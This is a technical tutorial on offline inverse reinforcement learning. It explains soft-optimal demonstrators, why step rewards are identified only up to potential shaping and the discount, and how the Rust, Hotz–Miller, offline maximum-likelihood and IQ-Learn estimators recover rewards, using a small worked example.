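# Inverse reinforcement learning from offline trajectories: inferring a reward for each step, and how far to trust it

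## Step rewards, recorded trajectories and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each step of a process a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes down this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of what a person or a program did, such as the routes of taxi drivers, the treatment decisions of physicians or the control inputs of a helicopter pilot, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In offline IRL, that record is the only source of data, so nobody can try a new action or ask for another score.

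### Processes and rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the process is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The decision maker takes an action a, and the process moves to a new state s′, either with certainty (a deterministic process) or with fixed probabilities P(s′|s,a). Each move (s, a, s′) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions from a starting state to an end state is a trajectory. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

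A step reward r is a number attached to one transition. The decision maker cares about the sum of step rewards along the trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. Setting γ = 1 removes the discounting.

A terminal reward, by contrast, depends only on the final result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on this problem, uses the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing along the way. Programs have reached superhuman play from that signal alone, but they needed enormous numbers of games against themselves. A loss after sixty moves doesn't show which move caused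 it, and a learner can only separate good moves from bad by averaging over many finished games.

The same problem arises in search. A program that builds an object in ten steps, with ten options at each, can produce ten billion finished objects, and a terminal reward ranks only those. With a score for each step, the program could keep the ten best partial objects at every stage and evaluate fewer than a thousand transitions in all. The quality of the result would depend heavily on whether the scores can be trusted, since a step that scores well now may still lead to a poor finished object.

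It is often easier to demonstrate a task than to write down a reward that specifies what counts as doing it well. Rawat and Rust repeat two well-known examples, a robot cleaning a table and a robot scrambling an egg. A reward inferred from demonstrations can then be used to train a new policy in simulation, including for situations the demonstrations never reached. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

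### What the record contains

The offline dataset, D = {(sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ)}, is a list of transitions produced by a demonstrator, which is the person, program or policy whose behaviour we want to explain. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, treats each transition as drawn independently from the situations that a single demonstrator's policy visits.

The rewards are missing. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning every transition comes with the reward it earned, and the learner's job is to find a better policy. Here that column is blank, which is what makes the problem an inverse one. The list also leaves out where the untaken actions would have led, what the demonstrator believed about the consequences, and how heavily the demonstrator discounted the future. (Some datasets do include a score for each finished trajectory. That opens another route, which is to train a terminal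 reward model to predict the score.)

### The soft-optimal model of behaviour

Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. The obvious assumption, that the demonstrator always takes the best action, has two problems. It doesn't fit real records, in which the same person does different things in the same state on different days. It also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

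The rule that most current work uses is softer: better actions are more likely, and exponentially so. It needs two quantities. The action value Q(s,a) is the long-run worth of taking action a in state s, and the soft value V(s) is the worth of being in state s at all. They define each other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

E is the average over possible next states, log is the natural logarithm, and r(s,a) is the step reward, averaged over next states when they are random. Substituting the second line into the first gives the soft Bellman equation. When γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one bounded solution, which Kang proves by showing that each round of substitution multiplies any error by at most γ. A process that always ends after a few steps needs no discount, because V can be set to zero at the end states and computed backwards from there.

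The policy follows directly:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b), or equivalently log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A policy of this form is soft-optimal, and the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the soft advantage of the action. The second version of the formula is central to inverse reinforcement learning because we can estimate its left side by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. If the demonstrator takes one action four times as often as another in a given state, the two Q values differ by log 4.

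The exponentials come from an optimisation. Suppose the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus, −Σ π log π, which is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and largest for one that picks evenly among its options. In a single state, the demonstrator chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) plus that bonus. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a) = Q(a) + constant, which is the formula above, and the maximum value, V, is log Σ exp Q. V is therefore a smooth approximation to the maximum Q in the state, never below it and never above it by more than the log of the number of actions. V is higher in a state with several decent options than in a state with only one of them.

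This requires the demonstrator to look ahead to the end of the process, because Q includes everything that follows, including the demonstrator's own later deviations. Strictly, the probabilities P are the demonstrator's beliefs, but analysts usually assume these are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Deviations must also become rarer as they lose more value, and the relation between value lost and frequency must be the same in every state. A chess player who tends to overlook knight forks violates this last assumption, because they make serious mistakes more often in positions with forks than in others.

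In the general model, a free parameter σ sets that exchange rate by dividing Q inside the exponentials. As σ falls towards zero, the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser, and as σ grows, the choices approach uniform randomness. Setting σ = 1, as here, means measuring rewards in units of the demonstrator's noise.

In return, the model tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it gives every possible set of demonstrations some probability, so a clumsy move is unlikely but does not break the inference. This tolerance is nearly a requirement for learning from human demonstrators.

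### Two origins of one model

In machine learning, the problem goes back to *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), in which Ng and Russell asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Many rewards do, so they proposed choosing the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced strict optimality with probabilities. In a deterministic process, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They fitted this model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey,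 2010) extended the idea to random processes by counting the randomness in the decision maker's choices but not in the world. That version gives the equations above.

Economists were inferring rewards from recorded decisions by the 1980s. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. From ten years of records on 104 buses, Rust inferred the costs that would make those decisions sensible, including the cost of annoyed passengers, which did not appear in any ledger. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" problem. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from about 82,000 to 387,000, whereas a simple optimiser would replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust concluded that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records did not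 show.

Rust's decision maker makes no mistakes. Each action has its ordinary reward plus a shock that only the decision maker can see, and the decision maker takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises in the study of extreme values) with mean zero and unit scale. Then the probability that a given action has the highest total is exactly exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q, and the expected value of the highest total is log Σ exp Q. These are the same equations as in entropy-regularised IRL. Economists call Rust's model dynamic discrete choice, and Kang gives a full proof that it matches entropy-regularised IRL, meaning that the same reward and discount produce the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories.

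No amount of (s, a, s′) data can therefore distinguish the two explanations. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred reward to correct the demonstrator, because an unusual action is a lapse under one explanation and a good decision made for hidden reasons under the other. Rust's version also exposes a weakness, because it requires that shocks carry over from one month to the next only through the recorded state. Rust admits that this is a strong assumption, and a bad gearbox that only Zurcher knew about would violate it.

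### A running example

A small deterministic process with no discounting illustrates the calculation. From the start, the agent moves to A or B. From A it moves to x or y, and from B it moves to y or z. The process ends at x, y or z. The step from A to x earns a reward of log 4 (about 1.39), the step from B to z earns log 2 (about 0.69), and every other step earns zero.

Work backwards. The end states have value zero, so at A and B each Q is just the reward of the last step:

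V(A) = log(exp(log 4) + exp(0)) = log(4 + 1) = log 5

V(B) = log(exp(0) + exp(log 2)) = log(1 + 2) = log 3

The two first steps earn nothing themselves, so their Q values are the values of the places they lead to:

V(start) = log(5 + 3) = log 8

The demonstrator therefore goes to A with probability 5/8 and to B with probability 3/8. From A the odds are 4/5 for x and 1/5 for y. From B they are 1/3 for y and 2/3 for z. Multiplying along each path gives:

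| Path | Total reward | Exponential of total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A → x | log 4 | 4 | 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2 |
| start → A → y | 0 | 1 | 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/8 |
| start → B → y | 0 | 1 | 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 |
| start → B → z | log 2 | 2 | 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 |

The third column sums to 8, and dividing each entry by 8 gives the fourth. This is the path rule of the 2008 taxi paper. It holds because, in a deterministic process without discounting, log π(a|s) = r + V(s′) − V(s). Summing this along a path cancels every intermediate V and leaves the total reward minus V(start).

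Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with an older one in which the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary Q, the total reward from taking that action and playing perfectly afterwards. In the example, that demonstrator would give A and B weights of 4 and 2, and so go to A two times in three. The two paths that end in y would then have probabilities of 2/15 and 1/9, even though their total rewards are the same. Because it uses the blurred maximum, the soft-optimal model gives paths with the same total reward the same probability, whatever branches they pass on the way.

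The example also shows that a step reward may not be a useful hint. At the start both steps earn zero, so step rewards alone give someone searching for x no reason to choose one over the other. The preference for A appears in Q and in the soft advantages, log(5/8) and log(3/8).

In the inverse problem, an observer knows the map but must infer the step rewards from recorded trajectories. Here the observer has 800 trajectories in exactly these proportions: 400 through A to x, 100 through A to y, 100 through B to y and 200 through B to z. Counting them gives the choice probabilities, and so the gap in Q between the two options in each state: log 4 at A, log 2 at B and log(5/3) at the start. But the gap at the start could come from a reward for reaching A itself or from the prospect of x beyond it, and the counts would be the same. The step rewards of log 4 and log 2 above would produce these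 frequencies, but so would other step rewards.

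## Why the same behaviour fits many step rewards

In the running example, we can move some of the reward to earlier steps. We add log 5 to the step into A and subtract log 5 from both steps out of A, then do the same at B with log 3.

| Step | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0 | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| start → B | 0 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| A → x | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 4 − log 5 ≈ −0.22 |
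| A → y | 0 | −log 5 ≈ −1.61 |
| B → y | 0 | −log 3 ≈ −1.10 |
| B → z | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 − log 3 ≈ −0.41 |

Every path goes through either A or B, and gains on its first step what it loses on its second. The four totals are still log 4, 0, 0 and log 2, so the path probabilities don't change and both columns fit the 800 recorded trajectories equally well. But the columns rank the steps differently. A → x is the best step under the original reward and slightly bad under the shifted one, while start → A goes from being worth nothing to being the best step. The amounts shifted are also arbitrary, and moving a million units at A would have fitted the trajectories just as well.

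### Potential shaping

The general version of this move is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, Φ(A) = log 5, Φ(B) = log 3 and Φ is zero everywhere else. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and showed that it never changes which policies are optimal.

It also leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged, and Kang gives a short proof. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r. The candidates for r′ are Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). They have to satisfy the two equations that define Q and V, and they do:

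log Σₐ exp Q′(s,a) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a) − Φ(s)) = V(s) − Φ(s) = V′(s)

E[r′] + γE[V′(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = Q′(s,a)

The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the values under r′. Φ(s) cancels in the soft advantage, which gives Q′ − V′ = Q − V. The soft advantage is the log of the policy, so the policy is also the same.

In a process that ends, Φ must be equal at all end states, and by convention it is zero there. Raising Φ at only one end state would add reward to the one path that ends there without reducing the reward of any other path, which would change the behaviour.

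### The converse

Potential shaping is also the only freedom, as long as the environment and the discount are known and the data cover everything. Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy π. Then log π(a|s) equals r₁(s,a) + γE[V₁(s′)] − V₁(s), and it also equals the same expression with r₂ and V₂. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = V₁ − V₂

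which is potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the version for entropy-regularised demonstrators and put it in a particularly useful form. Choose any function v of the state whatsoever. Then exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its soft value:

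r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

So the observer can compute the first term from the record and choose the others freely. Cao and colleagues also use a count to explain how much of the reward is undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one per state. The running example has six step rewards and three independent choice frequencies, which leaves the values of the start, A and B undetermined.

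The exponential form of the choice rule doesn't cause this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the entropy bonus with other smooth, strongly convex penalties on the policy. This changes the recovered rewards but not the condition for identifying them.

When outcomes are random, even more step rewards fit the same behaviour. A step reward may depend on where the step ends up, but the demonstrator chooses an action before knowing the outcome, so only the average reward over possible outcomes affects the choice. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and −98. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution.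 It proves that the only reward changes that leave a soft-optimal policy the same are potential shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two.

Demonstrations also don't constrain the rewards of transitions that never occur. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for fixed-length processes with very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the joint angles of a robot. Two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes on sets of transitions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. In a finite process, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so these sets contain only transitions that can't be reached from the start. This assumes unlimited data. A real dataset also misses many transitions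 that the demonstrator could have made, and it doesn't directly constrain their rewards either.

### What behaviour does fix

For a deterministic process without discounting, the path rule rearranges to

total reward of a path = V(start) + log(probability of the path)

The observer can estimate the second term by counting. V(start) is unknown, but it is the same for every path from that start, so behaviour determines the path totals up to a constant. In the example, every reward that fits the record makes the path to x worth log 2 more than the path to z. Behaviour does not constrain how each total is divided among the steps.

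Scores for finished paths wouldn't settle how the reward is divided among steps either. Skalse and colleagues show that even if every possible path from the start came with its exact total reward, the step rewards could still be changed by any potential shaping with Φ(start) = 0. The scores would supply only the missing constant. To learn how good an individual step is, an observer needs information that separates the step from what comes after it.

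In a random process, the path totals also become uncertain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the general formula, which adds a luck term to the total. At each step, this term is the value of the state that came up minus the average value of the states that could have. It depends on V, which behaviour does not fix. For example, if a gambler always buys the same lottery ticket, we can infer that the ticket is worth its price on average, but not how much better it is to win than to lose.

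### Demonstrators who make no mistakes

All of this relies on the demonstrator's noise. If the demonstrator in the running example were a strict optimiser, all 800 trajectories would go through A to x. The observer could conclude little more than that no other path has a higher total reward. The paths to y and z could be nearly as good or much worse, and the observer would never see what the demonstrator does at B.

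Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition for this case. Let r be a list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ the same table when the agent takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

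(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r lists the long-run value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Under this condition, the demonstrator's action in every state leads, on average, to at least as much value as any alternative. Each inequality is linear in r, so the compatible rewards fill a region with flat sides. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal rather than strictly optimal, the constraints on r are equations instead of inequalities.

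The region always contains the all-zero reward, along with every positive multiple of each of its members. Amin and Singh call this part of the problem representational and consider it superficial, because an agent behaves the same whether we count its reward in dollars or in cents. They call the rest experimental, meaning that different preferences produce the same choices in this one environment. Watching the same agent in other environments can remove that part. If the demonstrator is noisy and the noise level is known, the scale of the reward is no longer arbitrary.

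How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward inferred from a soft-optimal demonstrator ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the data came from. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, there are always two rewards that fit the behaviour but rank some policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. The inferred reward may even misidentify the best policies unless the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. A demonstrator who makes mistakes at the right rate is therefore more informative for a search program that needs several good candidates, not only the best one.

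### Which uses survive

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. They treat the data source as a function f that turns the true reward into data, and the intended use as a function g that turns a reward into a result. The data are good enough for the use exactly when all rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result, meaning that f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

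The test puts data sources and uses in a single order, from least to most ambiguous. The action values Q are among the least ambiguous. Given Q, we can compute V and subtract its expected discounted value at the next state, which leaves the average reward of each step with no shaping. A soft-optimal policy is more ambiguous because computing it from Q discards V, which can't be recovered from the policy. The behaviour of a strictly optimal agent is among the most ambiguous, so nearly any data source is enough if we only want an optimal policy for the same environment. One exception is a ranking of trajectories that doesn't indicate how much better one is than another. In a random environment, such a ranking may not show whether a gamble is worth taking.

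The shifted reward is safe to use for retraining in the same environment, because a learner ends up with the same policy as it would under the original reward. It may learn at a different speed, since the shifted reward already favours A on the first step. Comparing whole policies is also safe, because shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount.

Comparing steps by their rewards fails for steps in different states, as the table at the start of this section shows, and it can also fail within a single state. At the start, the original reward is equal for A and B, the shifted reward is 0.51 higher for A, and a potential of 1 at B and 0 at A would make the reward higher for B. The soft advantages are the same in all three cases, so a program can use them to compare the options in one state.

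A cut-off on step rewards has no meaning until someone fixes the potentials. Suppose a search program saves time by discarding every step with a reward below −0.5. It keeps all six steps under the original reward, but under the shifted reward it discards A → y and B → y. It can then never build y, which the demonstrator produced in a quarter of the trajectories. Pruning of this kind is one proposed use of step rewards in GFlowNets, which are generators that build objects step by step.

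Predictions for a changed environment fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent can now stop at A for a step reward of zero. Under the original reward, the new path has a total reward of 0 and so a weight of 1. The old paths have weights of 4, 1, 1 and 2, so the new path's probability is 1/9. Under the shifted reward, the agent gains log 5 for reaching A and stops before the next step subtracts it. The new path then has a weight of 5 and a probability of 5/13. The predictions would match if stopping had a reward of −log 5 in the second case, but setting that reward requires knowing Φ(A), which the 800 trajectories do not contain.

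| Use of the inferred reward | Does the result survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy in the same environment | Yes | Shaping leaves the policy unchanged |
| Ranking whole policies in the same environment | Yes | Every policy's expected total shifts equally |
| Ranking finished paths from one start, without randomness | Yes | Behaviour fixes totals up to a constant |
| Comparing actions in one state by soft advantage | Yes | Φ(s) cancels |
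| Comparing steps by their step rewards | No | Each reward contains an unknown difference of potentials |
| Discarding steps below a cut-off | No | The potentials decide which steps fall below it |
| Predicting behaviour after the rules change | No | New steps do not carry the matching potentials |
| Planning with a different discount | No | The potentials no longer cancel along a path |

The table assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator and unlimited data.

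These failures affect the main reason for inferring a reward, which is to use it when the environment changes. Someone who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment can copy the choice frequencies without inferring a reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when a policy change alters their circumstances, so a forecaster needs to know what people want and can't rely on what they used to do. A reward that fits the old data perfectly may not help predict what they will do after the change.

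Small changes to the environment don't guarantee small errors either. In the example with rewards of 100 and −98, raising the probability of the first outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average reward from 1 to 20.8, while the average for the equivalent rewards of 1 and 1 stays at 1. Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement between two rewards on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies the same way) to 1 (the maximum). If the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, even in a single state, there are two rewards that both fit the data but have a disagreement of 1 in the new environment.

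The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that badly behaved rewards fit the data, but an algorithm that prefers simple rewards may never choose one. It also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of a step. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible, but the potentials remain, and the stopping example uses only those.

### When the discount is unknown

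So far the observer has known γ, but behaviour alone can't reveal it. To see why, set v to zero everywhere in the formula of Cao and colleagues. The reward becomes log π(a|s), and γ drops out. This one reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour under every discount, from complete indifference to the future up to nearly full weight on it. An observer who assumes the wrong γ will still find rewards that fit perfectly, with no warning in the data. (Two demonstrators who share a reward but discount it differently can usually settle the question between them.)

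A wrong discount can seriously distort how paths are ranked, because potentials cancel only under the discount that produced them. Suppose the observer infers a reward in the running example without discounting, the reward includes Φ(A) = 100, and someone then plans with γ = 0.9. The step into A adds 100 and the step out subtracts 100, which is discounted to 90, so every path through A gains 10. That outweighs all the real differences between the paths. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 1,000 has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the two discounts differ and actions have some influence on what happens next, two rewards that fit the data can again disagree by the maximum amount.

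People may not have a single γ. Experiments in psychology and economics suggest that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t steps away, where k is a constant. Under any discounting other than exponential, a person's preference between plans can reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so it seems worth doing. Once the person has paid, the rest is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

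The same reward now leads to different behaviour depending on how people handle their own changes of mind. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, while a naive one buys it and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type. For the naive and sophisticated types, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, in which all the action values in a state again shift by the same amount. The modified shaping has no simple formula, so an analyst has to compute it backwards from the end of the process.

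Using the inferred reward to help the gym member follow a more consistent plan means optimising that reward with an ordinary discount γ. In the hyperbolic case with k = 1, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one. If γ is anything other than 1/2, then for all three types, and in almost any process that ends within a fixed number of steps, every possible true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal plan. The gym member's visits and missed sessions, however many we record, therefore can't by themselves determine what the plan should be.

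## Estimating step rewards from the demonstrator's choice probabilities

The formula of Cao and colleagues turns any set of state values into a reward that fits the behaviour. The most direct way to estimate a reward from data runs along the same lines. It fits the demonstrator's choices by maximum likelihood, which gives action values Q, and then reads off the reward by rearranging the equation that defines Q:

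r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The choice probabilities determine only the differences between Q values within a state, so the level in each state has to be fixed another way. Estimating E[V(s′)] is also difficult because it is an average over possible next states, and each recorded transition contains only one of them.

The likelihood term is the same throughout. Let π_Q be the soft-optimal policy for a candidate Q. The log-likelihood of the record is the sum of log π_Q(aᵢ|sᵢ) over all its transitions, and it is highest when π_Q matches the demonstrator's choice frequencies. Maximising the log-likelihood alone is behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator without inferring a reward.

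### Rust's nested fixed point

Rust's method needs the record, the discount, the transition probabilities P and a formula for the reward with a few unknown numbers θ. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ by repeated substitution until the values converge. An outer loop uses the resulting choice probabilities to compute the likelihood of the recorded choices, then adjusts θ to raise it.

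Suppose an analyst of the running example assumes that only A → x and B → z earn anything, and starts with both rewards at zero. The inner loop then gives the two options at every choice equal probability and predicts 200 trajectories on each path, for a log-likelihood of about −1,109. The record has 400 trajectories ending at x, so the outer loop raises the reward for A → x. It leaves the reward for B → z unchanged at first, because the predicted 200 trajectories already match the record. The search ends with rewards of log 4 for A → x and log 2 for B → z, where all the predicted counts match the record and the log-likelihood is about −970.

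The formula determines which of the equivalent rewards we get. If we instead assume that start → B, A → x and B → y have zero reward, we get log 4 for start → A, −log 4 for A → y and log 2 for B → z, with the same likelihood.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Each round of substitution covers every state and action and multiplies the error by γ. With γ = 0.95, it takes about 90 rounds to reduce the error a hundredfold, and the outer loop repeats them for every candidate θ. Ten state variables with 20 values each make about 10¹³ states. Su and Judd (2012) removed the nesting by treating the Bellman equation as a constraint in a single optimisation, but Kang points out that their version still requires P.

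### Hotz–Miller inversion

Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to avoid solving the soft Bellman equation for every trial reward. Their starting point is that the choice probabilities already contain the differences in Q:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

To fix the level in each state, the analyst can name an anchor action a₀, whose reward is declared known. For that action, Q(s,a₀) equals V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and it also equals r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′)]. Setting the two equal gives

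V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

We know or can estimate everything on the right except V, and the equation is linear in V. Once we have V, we can get the rest of Q from the Q differences, and then the reward from the rearranged Bellman equation.

In the running example, suppose the anchor is B at the start and y at both A and B, all with zero reward. Then V(A) = −log(1/5) = log 5 and V(B) = −log(1/3) = log 3. The reward for A → x is log(4/5) + log 5 = log 4. All six steps get their original rewards because the anchors also earn zero in the original reward. Different anchors would have given a different reward from the same family.

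A good anchor can make the calculation very short. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping an engine costs its mileage and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to it with equal probability, while replacing it costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount is 0.95. With replacement as the anchor, the equation at mileage 1 has V(1) on both sides, so

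V(1) = (−5 − log π(replace | 1)) / 0.05

The simulated manager replaces 9.3% of engines at mileage 1, which gives V(1) ≈ −52.4. Dividing by 0.05 makes this estimate sensitive to sampling error. In one small sample, the manager replaced 37 of 449 engines (8.2%), which would give −50.1. However, an error that is the same in every state changes each step reward by only 1 − γ times its size, which is about 0.12 here.

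Most problems have no action that resets the state, so the analyst has to estimate P and either solve the linear equation or simulate long runs of anchor actions. Hotz and Miller's method then replaces Rust's computational problem with the statistical problem of estimating P accurately. Errors in that estimate build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and P becomes very hard to estimate as the number of state variables grows.

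### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng and colleagues (2023) put neural networks in place of the reward formula and the table of states. Their algorithm needs only the record and the discount:

1. Fit a model of the environment, P̂, to the recorded transitions.
2. For the current reward r_θ, find the soft-optimal policy inside that model.
3. Change θ in the direction that makes the recorded actions more likely under this policy.
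4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward settles.

Step 2 also includes a conservative penalty that discourages the policy from relying on states and actions that rarely appear in the record. Kang regards the method as a neural version of Hotz–Miller because both depend on an estimated P̂, but the loop is at least as close to Rust's.

Training produces a reward network that can score any step. The objective doesn't distinguish between equivalent rewards, so the result depends on which of them the network can represent and, if it can represent several, on where training started. A network that takes only the state as input may rule out most of the equivalent rewards, but one that takes both state and action generally won't. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence to the best solution only for rewards that are linear in known features. The error bound also includes a term for errors in P̂, which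 more reward training can't reduce.

### IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues removed the inner loop altogether in *IQ-Learn* (2021). Their method trains Q directly and defines the reward from it, as r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Whatever Q is, it solves the soft Bellman equation for r_Q, so there is nothing left to solve. In Kang's presentation, training maximises

J(Q) = E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] − λ · E[ψ(r_Q(s,a))]

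Here s₀ is the starting state. The averages of r_Q and ψ are over the demonstrator's transitions, with a transition t steps after the start weighted by (1 − γ)γᵗ. The regulariser ψ, for example ψ(x) = x²/4, penalises large rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Now add any number c(s) to all the Q values in each state s. V(s) also rises by c(s), and r_Q changes by c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. Along a trajectory, the discounted changes in reward are

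c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) + … = c(s₀)

The average reward therefore rises by (1 − γ)E[c(s₀)] and the starting-value term falls by the same amount, so their sum does not change. If c(s) = −V(s), V becomes zero everywhere and r_Q becomes log π_Q(a|s), so the sum is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. This means IQ-Learn without its regulariser is behaviour cloning, which is why supervised fine-tuning of a language model can be seen as a special case of IQ-Learn.

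So the regulariser alone determines the reward. When λ is very small, IQ-Learn fits the choices as well as it can and, among the equivalent rewards, returns the one with the smallest average square. The table shows the result for the 800 trajectories, using plain sums over steps instead of the discounted averages.

| Step | Hotz–Miller, anchors above | IQ-Learn, very small λ |
|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0 | 0.12 |
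| start → B | 0 | −0.20 |
| A → x | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| A → y | 0 | −0.99 |
| B → y | 0 | −0.66 |
| B → z | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Both columns fit the record perfectly, but under IQ-Learn the step to z gets almost no reward and the steps to y look harmful. The penalty counts common steps more heavily, so it allows large rewards mainly on rare ones. The penalty is a reasonable way to keep training stable, but its effect on the rewards isn't evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. A larger λ would also start to worsen the fit to the choices.

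Kang and colleagues object that the Q from this kind of method may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make it invalid to compute a reward from Q. That seems too strong, since Q always satisfies the equation for r_Q. But the objection holds for the true reward, because the objective doesn't tie Q to that reward.

### Why squaring a one-sample target goes wrong

To avoid estimating P, a method can use the recorded next state in place of the average over next states. This is harmless where V(s′) enters linearly, because the sampling errors average out. It isn't harmless inside a square. Since the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance,

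E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² · Var(V(s′))

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which we want to make zero. The second, the double-sampling bias, depends on V, which we are also fitting, so an optimiser can lower the loss by making the values of the possible next states more similar than they should be.

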